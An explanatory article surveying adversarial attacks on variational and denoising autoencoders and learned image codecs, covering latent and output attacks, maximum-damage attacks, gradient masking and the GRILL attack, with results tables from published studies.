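# Adversarial robustness of variational and denoising autoencoders

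## Autoencoders, denoising training and adversarial inputs

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. It needs no labels because it is trained to reproduce its input. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data, remove noise and supply features to other programs; variational autoencoders can also generate new data. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working on inputs chosen to make it fail. Early research on it focused on classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. In this research, autoencoders first appeared as a possible defense for classifiers, and became targets themselves only around 2016.

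### Encoder, code and decoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps an input x to a latent code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to a reconstruction x̂. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) describe a simple version in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*. Its encoder multiplies the input by a weight matrix, adds an offset and applies a sigmoid function to each result. The decoder has the same form with its own weights, sometimes without the sigmoid. Later encoders have many more layers, but the encoder and decoder still serve the same purposes. Training adjusts both at once to minimize the average reconstruction error over the training set. For real-valued data, this error is usually the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖².

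If the code has as many numbers as the input, the network can copy the input, reach zero error and learn nothing useful. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, a code much smaller than the input. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and a typical autoencoder might encode it in 20 numbers. If the encoder and decoder are linear and the error is squared, such a network finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, which summarises data along its directions of greatest variation. Nonlinear layers allow more flexible summaries. In both cases, the training objective is only to keep the average error small on data like the training set, and it doesn't explicitly limit how far the code can move when the input changes slightly.

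### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) interprets the autoencoder as a probabilistic model. It assumes that a random process draws a code z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), and then draws a data point x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on the code. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, so the coordinates of z are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The decoder network defines p(x|z) by computing from the code the mean of a Gaussian for each pixel or, for black-and-white images, the probability that each pixel is on.

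Under this model the likelihood of an image is p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, an average over every possible code. With a neural network as decoder, nobody can compute that integral exactly, and the same goes for the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced a given image. The encoder's job in a variational autoencoder (VAE) is to approximate that posterior. For one training image the procedure runs as follows:

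1. The encoder takes x and outputs a vector of means μ(x) and a vector of standard deviations σ(x). Together they define a Gaussian over codes, q(z|x).
2. The program draws a random vector η from a standard Gaussian and sets z = μ(x) + σ(x)·η, multiplying coordinate by coordinate.
3. The decoder turns z into a distribution over images. Its mean can serve as the reconstruction.
4. The program computes the training objective and adjusts the weights of both networks to raise it.

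Step 2 samples from a Gaussian indirectly so that all the randomness comes from outside, through η. This makes z depend smoothly on μ and σ, so gradients can flow back through the sampling step into the encoder. Training needs these gradients, and so does an attacker, who follows them further back, to the input pixels.

The objective is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x), with z drawn from q(z|x).

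The expectation is the reconstruction term, the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it equals the negative squared error, up to constants. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. Here it penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from the prior.

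For Gaussians the penalty has a closed form, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each coordinate of the code. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information. It is about 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and about 6.3 when μ = 3 and σ = 0.1. Precise codes far from the origin have large penalties, so training settles on them only where they improve the reconstruction by more than the penalty they add.

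The ELBO is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the mismatch between the encoder's Gaussian and the true posterior. A VAE is therefore a density model (a model that assigns inputs a likelihood, or an estimate or bound of it) only in a qualified sense. It readily provides a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but this bound can be far too low for an input whose posterior the encoder approximates poorly.

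### The denoising autoencoder

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, attacked the copying problem from another side. They left the size of the code alone and spoiled the input. Training takes a clean x, makes a randomly corrupted copy x̃, passes the copy through the encoder f and the decoder g, and measures the error against the clean original:

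minimise E[L(x, g(f(x̃)))], where L is the reconstruction error.

In the 2008 experiments, the corruption set a fixed share of randomly chosen pixels to zero. The 2010 paper added Gaussian noise and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which sets some pixels to their minimum or maximum value. Training applies a new random corruption each time it uses an image. The network cannot succeed by copying its input, because the copy would include the corruption. To fill in a missing pixel, it has to use the dependencies between pixels.

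Vincent and colleagues used denoising autoencoders (DAEs) to learn good features for initialising deep classifiers, not to clean images. They corrupted inputs only while training each layer, and the finished encoders received clean data. Putting a DAE in front of a classifier to filter out an attack is a different use, and the success of DAEs at initialising classifiers is no evidence that they work as filters.

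A DAE outputs a cleaned-up image, not a likelihood for the input. That image can be read as the mean of a distribution over clean images given the corrupted one, but this conditional distribution is different from p(x). DAEs are connected to density in two ways, though neither lets the trained network compute how likely an image is. Vincent and colleagues showed in 2008 that the DAE training criterion is equivalent to maximising a variational bound for a particular generative model of the corrupted data, and the review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes the reconstruction as essentially a nearby point of higher density than the corrupted input.

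### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input, bounded in some norm, that an attacker chooses to make a model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the pixel values of a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled correctly by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The change was too small to see, but it made GoogLeNet mislabel the photograph.

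They found the shift with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), usually a much stronger attack, takes many smaller steps, perhaps a thousand, and projects the image back into the allowed region after each one.

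The size of that region is the perturbation budget. An L∞ budget of ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε. An L2 budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. On an MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1, moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures. Budgets in different norms, or on images of different sizes, cannot be compared directly.

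Small adversarial perturbations can have a large effect because their changes to individual pixels are chosen to add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a weighted sum. If the sum covers 784 pixels and every weight has magnitude m, moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 78.4m. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 2.8m. Denoising training uses random corruption, so a DAE that removes noise well may still be easy to attack.

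Norm budgets are used partly for convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that real attackers need not respect them, but argue that a model that fails within such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the test does not show that a model will withstand those conditions.

### What the attacker wants and knows

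An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce one output chosen in advance, such as the label "ostrich", and untargeted if any error will do. In a targeted attack on an autoencoder, the decoder is made to produce an image the attacker chose. The untargeted version, called the maximum-damage attack, moves the reconstruction or the code as far from normal as the limit on perturbation size allows.

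Terms for the attacker's knowledge are less settled. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, they can at most query the model and see its outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence in place. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box broadly enough to include adaptive attacks, but defence papers have not always used the term that way. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the example of HGD, a denoiser placed in front of an image classifier. Its "white-box" attacker had the classifier's weights but knew nothing of the denoiser, and so computed gradients as if the input went straight to the classifier. This is a very weak test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum standard for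 credible evaluation, under which the attacker should know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

Weak tests matter here because of gradient masking. A defence can make the gradients useless to an attacker, for example through a non-differentiable step, without removing the harmful perturbations. Standard attacks then fail and the defence looks strong. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the defence can often get round this with a different loss function or with queries alone. Even a sincere attempt at adaptive testing may fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and reduced the accuracy of each well below what had been claimed.

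### When an attack on a reconstruction counts as a success

A classifier's safety margin at an input can be defined as the radius of the largest ball around that input within which the label stays the same. A reconstruction has no such clear point of failure. Almost any change to the input changes the output a little, so someone has to choose a threshold for how much change is acceptable.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, chose not to set a threshold for a successful attack. For each of 25 random pairs of an original and a target image, they repeated the attack with 100 different penalties on the size of the perturbation, and plotted how close the reconstruction came to the target against how much the input was distorted. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, wanted to class each attack as a success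 or a failure. They suggest inspecting the result by eye for a single attack, but this is impractical for many attacks, so for those they use a classifier that labels the latent code. Their classifier was sometimes confident but wrong about codes far from the training data.

A second difficulty with VAEs is that their output is random. Encoding the same image twice gives two different codes and two different reconstructions, so part of any change after an attack is sampling noise. Tabacof and colleagues averaged over 100 samples for each point. *The Adversarial Robustness of VAEs* proposes a definition that accounts for this randomness. A model f is r-robust to a perturbation δ if the distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ is more likely to be at most r than to exceed it. The smallest such r is in effect the median distance by which the attack moves the output, so a smaller value means a more robust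 model. How large an r is tolerable still depends on what the reconstruction is for.

The randomness alone offers little protection. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws of η and follow the average. Tramèr and colleagues list this technique among the basic tools for attacking randomised models.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An attack on the autoencoder itself causes a wrong reconstruction or a wrong latent code. Kos and colleagues describe a scenario with no classifier, in which two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a picture that looks like a kitten, but the receiver's decoder turns its code into a request for money.

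An autoencoder can be used to defend a classifier, in one form of what researchers call purification. The input passes through the autoencoder, the classifier labels the reconstruction, and only the label matters. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies this defence to networks that identify the modulation of a radio signal. With an ordinary VAE and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1, classification accuracy fell to 84% under FGSM and 54% under PGD. A vector-quantised VAE, whose code consists of entries from a finite list, kept accuracy above 95% under both attacks for small to medium perturbations. The 30-point gap between the two attacks on the ordinary VAE at the same budget shows how much such figures can depend on the attack.

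An autoencoder can be robust at reconstruction and still give a classifier no protection against adversarial inputs. If an autoencoder copies its input perfectly, a tiny perturbation changes its output by the same tiny amount. Its reconstruction is therefore very robust, but the classifier receives the perturbation unchanged.

**Can a density model be the classifier?** Most classifiers are discriminative: they model only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given the input. A generative classifier models what the inputs of each class look like, p(x|y), and gets the label from Bayes' rule:

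p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) p(k), where k runs over all the labels.

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the y with the largest log p(x|y) + log p(y). The hope is that an image of a cat with a faint perturbation remains improbable as a dog, even if a discriminative network would be fooled. This requires the likelihoods to be right for inputs an attacker has chosen, which training on natural data does not guarantee. If the likelihoods are ELBOs from VAEs, they also depend on encoders, so an attacker can target the classifier by attacking an encoder. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was a generative classifier. Later work has continued the approach with newer density models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses an autoregressive image generator and so needs no VAE bound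 for its likelihoods.

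## Making a VAE reconstruct a target the attacker chose

In the compression scenario of Kos and colleagues, a picture of a kitten arrives as a request for money. The attacker does not control the bytes sent to the receiver, and needs only a copy of the shared VAE and a way to get the sender to pick a doctored image, such as posting it on a web page. The sender and receiver can also be the same person, who compresses a photograph for storage and opens it later. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, imagine a contract that becomes a different contract in transmission.

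An attacker may find it easy to get a copy of the model. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, attacked neural image codecs, which mostly follow the VAE design but round the code to discrete values before storing it. They assume a white-box attacker because a compression format has to be public for different devices to read each other's files.

### Three objectives

Kos and colleagues tried three attacks. In each, the attacker leaves the VAE's weights alone and searches for an input x* that minimises

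λ · distance(x, x*) + loss(x*),

where x is the original image and λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. The attacks differ only in the loss.

One option is to train a small classifier to label latent codes, which requires some labelled data, and then use existing attacks on classifiers to find an input whose code gets the target label. On MNIST the attack fooled the classifier almost every time, but many of the reconstructions did not look like the target digit. When the target was 4, no reconstruction counted as a 4, and most looked like 5s. This probably happened because the classifier was wrongly confident about codes far from the training data, and the decoder may not turn such codes into plausible images.

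The output attack uses the VAE's training loss, except that the reconstruction term compares the output with the reconstruction of a chosen target image instead of with the input. Each step of the search must run both the encoder and the decoder.

The latent attack searches for an adversarial input without using the decoder. The attacker encodes the target image once, then searches for an input whose code is close to the target's. Given the target's code, the decoder produces the target's reconstruction, whatever the input looked like. The attacker can also aim for the average code of many images, which helps if they want a digit with a particular slant, for example, but have no image of one.

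The table shows the average size of the perturbation and the time needed for 1,000 attacks. Each method used the same number of optimisation steps. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs. The model was a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained alongside a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, which makes the reconstructions sharper.

| Attack | What the attacker tries to match | Mean L2, MNIST | Seconds, MNIST | Mean L2, SVHN | Seconds, SVHN |
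|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached classifier | Target label | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss on the output | Target's reconstruction | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent matching | Target's code | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST the latent attack needed the least computation and the smallest changes to the input. Those changes were still not tiny, since they were slightly larger overall than a change of 0.1 to every pixel. Random noise of similar size left the reconstructions essentially unchanged.

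The success rates need careful interpretation because Kos and colleagues computed them by re-encoding each reconstruction and classifying its code. The latent attack had a 0% success rate from every starting digit when the target was one randomly chosen 8. The likely reason is that the classifier labelled that 8's reconstruction as a 0, since attacks starting from 0 never changed the label and attacks starting from any other digit always did. Success ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the starting digit, when the target was the average code of all the 8s.

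### Matching distributions instead of points

Kos and colleagues compared codes by Euclidean distance, using only the encoder's means. But a VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, and Tabacof and colleagues found that comparing whole distributions worked better. Their attack looks for a distortion d that solves

minimise KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|x_t)) + C‖d‖, subject to L ≤ x + d ≤ U.

Here x_t is the target image, L and U are the lowest and highest valid pixel values, and C plays the role of λ. The procedure is:

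1. Encode the target image and store its means and standard deviations.
2. Add a small initial distortion to the original image and encode the result.
3. Compute the objective and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Update the distortion, keep the pixels within their limits, and repeat from the encoding step.

For Gaussians with independent coordinates, the KL divergence is a sum with one term per coordinate of the code. If the attacked input has mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ in some coordinate, and the target has μₜ and σₜ, that coordinate contributes

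log(σₜ/σₐ) + (σₐ² + (μₐ − μₜ)²)/(2σₜ²) − ½.

For a code with just one coordinate and the two means one unit apart, the divergence is 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2 nats if both standard deviations are 0.5 (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If both are 0.1, it is 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 nats. The Euclidean distance between the means is 1 in both cases, but the distributions overlap much less in the second, where the means are ten standard deviations apart instead of two. The KL objective therefore gives the most weight to the coordinates that the encoder specifies precisely. If the VAE doesn't use a coordinate, and σ stays at 1 for every image, a gap of one unit adds only half a nat.

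The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With equal means, it is 10.4 nats when σₐ = 0.5 and σₜ = 0.1, but 1.1 nats when the standard deviations are swapped. The attack therefore penalises a code much more for being wider than the target's than for being narrower. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this asymmetry by averaging the divergences in the two directions.

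*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) called latent matching the most effective known attack on VAEs, and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still ranked it first. The 2021 paper replaced the penalty C‖d‖ with a fixed limit on the norm of d to make comparisons more consistent, because the same C can lead to a large distortion on one model and a small one on another.

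### A steady trade-off

Tabacof and colleagues ran the attack on each of their 25 image pairs at 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. The distance to the target fell almost linearly as distortion increased, then levelled off once the attacked code essentially equalled the target's code. They had hoped to see a sudden drop, where a little more distortion would flip the reconstruction to the target.

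This held for both VAEs and ordinary autoencoders on MNIST and SVHN. VAEs were slightly more resistant, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN ones. Distortions of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions, and the paper concludes that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

The same paper gives a good reason to be careful with that conclusion. When the researchers attacked classifiers on the same datasets, the probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly, but plotting the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), gave another nearly straight line. Suppose that increasing the distortion moves the logit steadily from −4 to 4. The probability goes from 2% to 98%, and nearly half of that change happens in the middle quarter of the range, between logits of −1 and 1. Internally, the classifier responds about as gradually as the autoencoder, but it has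 a last step, which the autoencoder's output lacks, that converts the gradual change into an abrupt one.

### Does attacking the output work?

Tabacof and colleagues first attacked the output by minimising its distance to the target, but this only blurred the reconstruction, so they attacked the latent code instead. Kos and colleagues report that what seems to them to be the same output attack was very successful, and note that Tabacof and colleagues do not give their exact settings.

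Kos and colleagues' results are more mixed than "very successful" suggests. On MNIST, the output and latent attacks did about equally well. On SVHN, the output attack failed for them too. With 0 as the target digit, about 5 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, compared with about 85 under the latent attack. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the output attack gave better results than the latent attack, with slightly less distortion (8.98 against 9.78).

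Even the 85-to-5 result does not compare the two attacks on equal terms. Both used λ = 10, but λ weighs the distortion against a different loss in each attack, and the two losses are on different scales. The latent attack's perturbations were about 19% larger. A smaller λ might have helped the output attack.

Other differences between the papers could also matter. Tabacof and colleagues attacked plain VAEs, whose reconstructions tend to be blurrier than those of a VAE-GAN. They also describe minimising the distance to the target image itself, which the decoder may be unable to produce, while Kos and colleagues aimed at the target's reconstruction, which the decoder can produce. Neither paper varied these choices one at a time, so we can't tell which was responsible.

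*Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another way an output attack can get stuck, this time on learned codecs. A good codec's output is nearly identical to its input, so near an ordinary image x, the direction that brings the output closer to the target x_t fastest is roughly x_t − x, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images. PGD follows this direction until it uses up the perturbation budget. The input is then the original image with a faint copy of the target on top, and the codec's output looks the same.

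To get any further, the attack has to reach inputs where the codec amplifies small changes. Liang and colleagues found that small steps rarely reach them, while large steps do but then overshoot. On a codec called LALIC, with an L∞ budget of 0.08 and 500 steps, a step size of 0.005 left the perturbation close to the ghost (cosine similarity 0.74). A step size of 0.01 moved it away from the ghost (similarity 0.21) but didn't settle on a good image. Starting at 0.01 and halving the step size after every fifth of the run produced much better results.

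This may have happened to Tabacof and colleagues, but that is a guess. Their VAEs compressed each image into 20 or 100 numbers and reproduced it much less accurately than a modern codec does.

### The area under the curve

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, turned its plots into a single score, the area under the curve. They call the plots distortion–distortion curves. The horizontal axis is the distortion of the input, scaled so that 1 is the distance between the original and target images, where the attacker could just submit the target. The vertical axis is the distance from the output to the target, scaled so that 1 is the distance for the original's normal reconstruction and 0 is the distance for the target's own reconstruction. An area near 1 means the output stayed far from the target even under heavy distortion, so higher scores mean more resistance.

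The experiment had 72 treatments, one for every combination of three datasets, six model variants, two code sizes and two places to attack (the latent code and the output). For each treatment, the researchers used 20 image pairs and 51 values of C, and averaged over 128 attacks at each value. They tested plain VAEs, convolutional VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its image on a canvas over several steps. They tested DRAW with and without its attention mechanism, which lets it work on a small window of the image at each step.

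These scores are averaged over the datasets and multiplied by 100. The last column, added here for comparison, is the lower of the two scores.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 | 27 |
| DRAW, no attention, 1 step | 19 | 27 | 19 |
| DRAW, attention, 1 step | 33 | 37 | 33 |
| DRAW, no attention, 16 steps | 75 | 26 | 26 |
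| DRAW, attention, 16 steps | 95 | 47 | 47 |

In the top row, attacking a plain VAE's output was almost as effective as attacking its code, even with the target image itself as the goal. This suggests that output attacks failed in 2016 because of the settings used, not because of a general property of VAEs.

The 16-step DRAW models are much less resistant to the output attack than to the latent attack, which was the standard one at the time. With attention, the score falls from 95, which indicates almost complete resistance, to 47. Without attention, it falls from 75 to 26, which is no better than a plain VAE. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence and attention contribute to resistance. The last column supports this, but recurrence contributes much less than the latent scores suggest.

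The paper doesn't investigate why the latent attack does so badly on DRAW. One possibility is that gradients become less useful when they have to pass through 16 recurrent steps, which would be a form of gradient masking. In any case, an attacker can try both attacks and keep whichever works, so robustness is at most the lower of the two scores. It is probably less than that, since the attacker can choose separately for each image and can also try attacks the researchers didn't.

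The success of latent matching can depend heavily on how many levels of latent variables the attacker matches. Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a VAE with many such levels, trained on CelebA. They compared images with a structural similarity measure on which 1 means identical. When they matched only the top two levels, the attacked reconstruction had a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and 0.25 to the original's. When they matched eight levels, the similarities were 0.42 and 0.46, so the attacked reconstruction stayed slightly closer to the original's.

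Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, give a more extreme example. They tried to make two different images compress to exactly the same file, so that the decoder would produce the same output for both and a digital signature on the file would be valid for both. PGD and another standard attack, Carlini–Wagner, failed every time, and ordinary gradient descent tended to turn the source image into a copy of the target. So they let the search change only a regular grid of pixels and kept most pixels fixed. This succeeded in 100% of attempts against two simple codecs at the three lowest quality settings. It succeeded in at most a third of attempts against a stronger codec, and never against any codec at quality settings of 5 and above.

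The new attack had no limit on distortion, while PGD had a limit of 0.1 per pixel. Relaxing that limit helped PGD little. By the time it succeeded in 5% of attempts, the image looked almost nothing like the source. Madden and colleagues also found that running parts of the codec at lower numerical precision reduced their own attack's success to zero. They did not design a new attack for the low-precision codec, so this result has the same weakness as PGD's success rates of zero.

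### Are autoencoders really harder to attack than classifiers?

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues agree with the 2016 paper that autoencoders are harder to attack. None of their attacks reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input. The classifier attack of Kos and colleagues also supports this, since it often changed the label of a code without making the decoder produce the corresponding digit.

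But an attacker can fool a digit classifier with any of nine wrong labels, whereas fully succeeding against an MNIST autoencoder requires all 784 pixels to match a particular target image. Most of the harm in the compression scenario doesn't require such a close match. A fake request for money can deceive the receiver even if its font differs from the one in the attacker's target image.

If the attacker only has to change what the image means, the gap looks smaller. The 85 convincing zeros on SVHN did not have to match the target image exactly. In the NVAE experiments, the attacked inputs had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, yet the reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and head orientation. Chen and Ma found it difficult to impose a whole target image on a high-resolution photograph, so they attacked small regions instead. In street scenes, they changed the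 numbers on car licence plates. Such a change would barely affect a whole-image measure, but it could matter a great deal if the image came from a traffic camera.

Attacks can target a whole image at high resolution, as Liang and colleagues showed on 768 × 512 photographs with four codecs. These attacks generally took thousands to tens of thousands of steps, whereas untargeted attacks usually succeed within tens to hundreds. With a budget of 0.10, about 14 times the one that fooled GoogLeNet, the longest runs produced reconstructions that differed from their targets by a root-mean-square error of about 7% to 12% of the pixel range. With a budget of 0.08, one codec needed about nine times as many bits for the attacked images as for clean ones, and another needed about 24 times as many, so a sender who looked at the file size might notice.

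The claim that autoencoders are harder to attack is therefore well supported for attackers who need a specific picture, but much weaker for those who need a different digit, face or number plate. A fair test would give attacks on autoencoders and classifiers the same goal and budget. For example, it could compare how much distortion it takes to make people read a reconstructed 7 as a 1 with how much it takes to make a classifier label a 7 as a 1. Tabacof and colleagues came closest by running both kinds of attack on the same datasets, but they measured the autoencoder attacks by distance to a target image and the classifier attacks by the probability of a label.

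Targeted scores also depend on which targets the researchers pick, as the example with the 8 showed. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) measures robustness with untargeted attacks because they can search for any perturbation that degrades the output.

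## Maximum-damage attacks and the risk of overstating robustness

An attacker who only wants to ruin a reconstruction doesn't need a target image. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, named this the maximum-damage attack. It has an output version and a latent version. With f as the encoder, g as the decoder and c as the perturbation budget, they are:

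output: maximise ‖g(f(x + δ)) − g(f(x))‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ c

latent: maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ c

Both compare the attacked result with the model's normal result on the clean image, so a VAE's ordinary blur doesn't count as damage. For an L∞ budget the search runs like this:

1. Start from a tiny random δ. (At δ = 0 the attacked and clean results coincide, so the squared distance has zero gradient and the search has no direction to follow.)
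2. Run x + δ through the model and compute the distance and its gradient with respect to δ.
3. Move δ a step in the direction that increases the distance.
4. Project: cut any pixel change larger than c back to c. With an L2 budget, shrink the whole perturbation to length c if it is longer than that.
5. Repeat until the distance stops growing.

As with targeted attacks, the latent version is cheaper, but it may spend its budget on parts of the code that the decoder ignores.

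Camuto and colleagues tested attacks that acted through the encoder's mean alone, its standard deviation alone, or both, on three datasets of small images, and found that most of the damage came through the mean.

### Why the search needs a budget

Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack and reported that it usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example. They set no fixed limit on the size of the change, only a penalty λ, and the distance they tried to increase has no upper bound.

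Suppose a simplified, linear encoder moves the code by a units for every unit of change in the input. The attacker then minimises λ‖δ‖ − a‖δ‖, or (λ − a)‖δ‖. If a is smaller than λ, the best perturbation is zero. If a is larger, a bigger perturbation is always better and the original picture disappears. No value of λ favours a moderate perturbation. Real encoders aren't linear, so a balance might exist for some images, but nothing guarantees it. Limiting the norm of δ removes the problem, because a continuous distance always has a maximum within a closed, bounded region.

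For small budgets, Kuzina and colleagues approximate the change in the encoder's mean as Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each code coordinate with respect to each pixel. J stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Under an L2 budget of c, the best δ lies along the direction that J stretches most and moves the code by c times the largest singular value. The opposite direction moves the code equally far, so even this approximation has more than one solution. Kuzina and colleagues ran six attacks on each image because different random starts led to different perturbations.

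*Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) reverses the problem by fixing the damage instead of the budget and looking for the weakest perturbation that pushes the reconstruction error past a threshold. With image codecs, an attacker can target the picture quality, the file size or both, as the survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) points out.

### How an attack can stall

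If an attack does little damage, either the model is robust or the search for a damaging input was poor. DRAW looked almost immune when attacks targeted its latent code, but less so when they targeted its output. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that poor searches are common with autoencoders and attribute them to near-zero singular values.

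Backpropagation computes the attacker's gradient by multiplying by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix in turn. A singular value of 0.01 shrinks the matching part of the gradient to a hundredth of its size. Three such layers in a row shrink it to a millionth if the directions they shrink line up. A layer is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest. Some ill-conditioning is unavoidable in an encoder that compresses, because it has to discard some directions, and training can make it worse.

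The same small singular values that shrink the gradient also shrink the perturbation on its way forwards, so a tiny gradient may correctly reflect how little a small step in that direction changes the output. But the budget usually allows steps well beyond the range where a linear approximation holds, and the damaging inputs may be out there. A search that uses only the local gradient has nothing to guide it towards them. This is gradient masking, which here arises without being built in as a defence.

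### GRILL

The paper's remedy is an attack called GRILL (Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers). Let D be the distance between the attacked and clean reconstructions, and dₖ the distance between the attacked and clean activations after layer k. For a network with n layers, GRILL maximises

L = D · S, where S = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ₋₁,

within the usual budget. By the product rule, its gradient is

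∇L = S·∇D + D·∇S.

Suppose ill-conditioned layers late in the decoder have reduced ∇D to a length of 0.0001, while ∇S, which includes the earlier layers, still has a length of 3. With S = 20 and D = 0.5, the first term has length 0.002 and the second has length 1.5. An ordinary output attack uses only ∇D, but GRILL keeps updating the perturbation as long as D is above zero and some layer still passes back a usable gradient.

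Maximising only S, the sum of the layer distances, would also keep the gradient from vanishing. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say the product is better because D scales the layer gradients, so the output still influences the search. That explanation is incomplete, because D is a single number and multiplying ∇S by it changes the length of the step but not its direction. If ∇D were zero, both attacks would move a given image in the same direction.

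The difference must come from the steps where ∇D is small but not zero. Dividing the gradient by L gives ∇D/D + ∇S/S, so a 1% rise in the output distance counts as much in GRILL's objective as a 1% rise in the layer sum, whatever units the layers use. The plain sum has no output term, so an attack that maximizes it can end up disturbing the middle of the network in ways that later layers undo.

### What GRILL found

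The main experiments used universal attacks, in which one perturbation has to work on every image. The baselines were latent and output attacks with three distance measures, and the score was the L2 distance between clean and attacked reconstructions over 2,000 images. TC-VAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between coordinates of the latent code, and β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a constant β. DiffAE uses a diffusion model as its decoder. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The defence in the last column moves the latent code towards more probable values before decoding, and the attacker optimised against it while it was active.

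| Model | Ill-conditioning | L∞ budgets | Extra damage over best baseline, no defence | Extra damage, defence active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe, many layers | 0.025–0.05 | 38–57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | Severe, last encoder layer | 0.21–0.30 | 14–16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | 0.04–0.07 | about equal | up to 78% |
| MAE | Mild | 0.05–0.09 | about equal | none |

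Without the defence, GRILL's gains are mostly larger on models with worse-conditioned layers, though TC-VAE is a mild exception. This pattern breaks down with the defence, where the gain on β-VAE is 78% despite its well-conditioned layers. The paper's explanation is that the defence acts on the latent code and suppresses attacks there, while GRILL can still exploit earlier layers. The defence has less effect on MAE's deterministic code.

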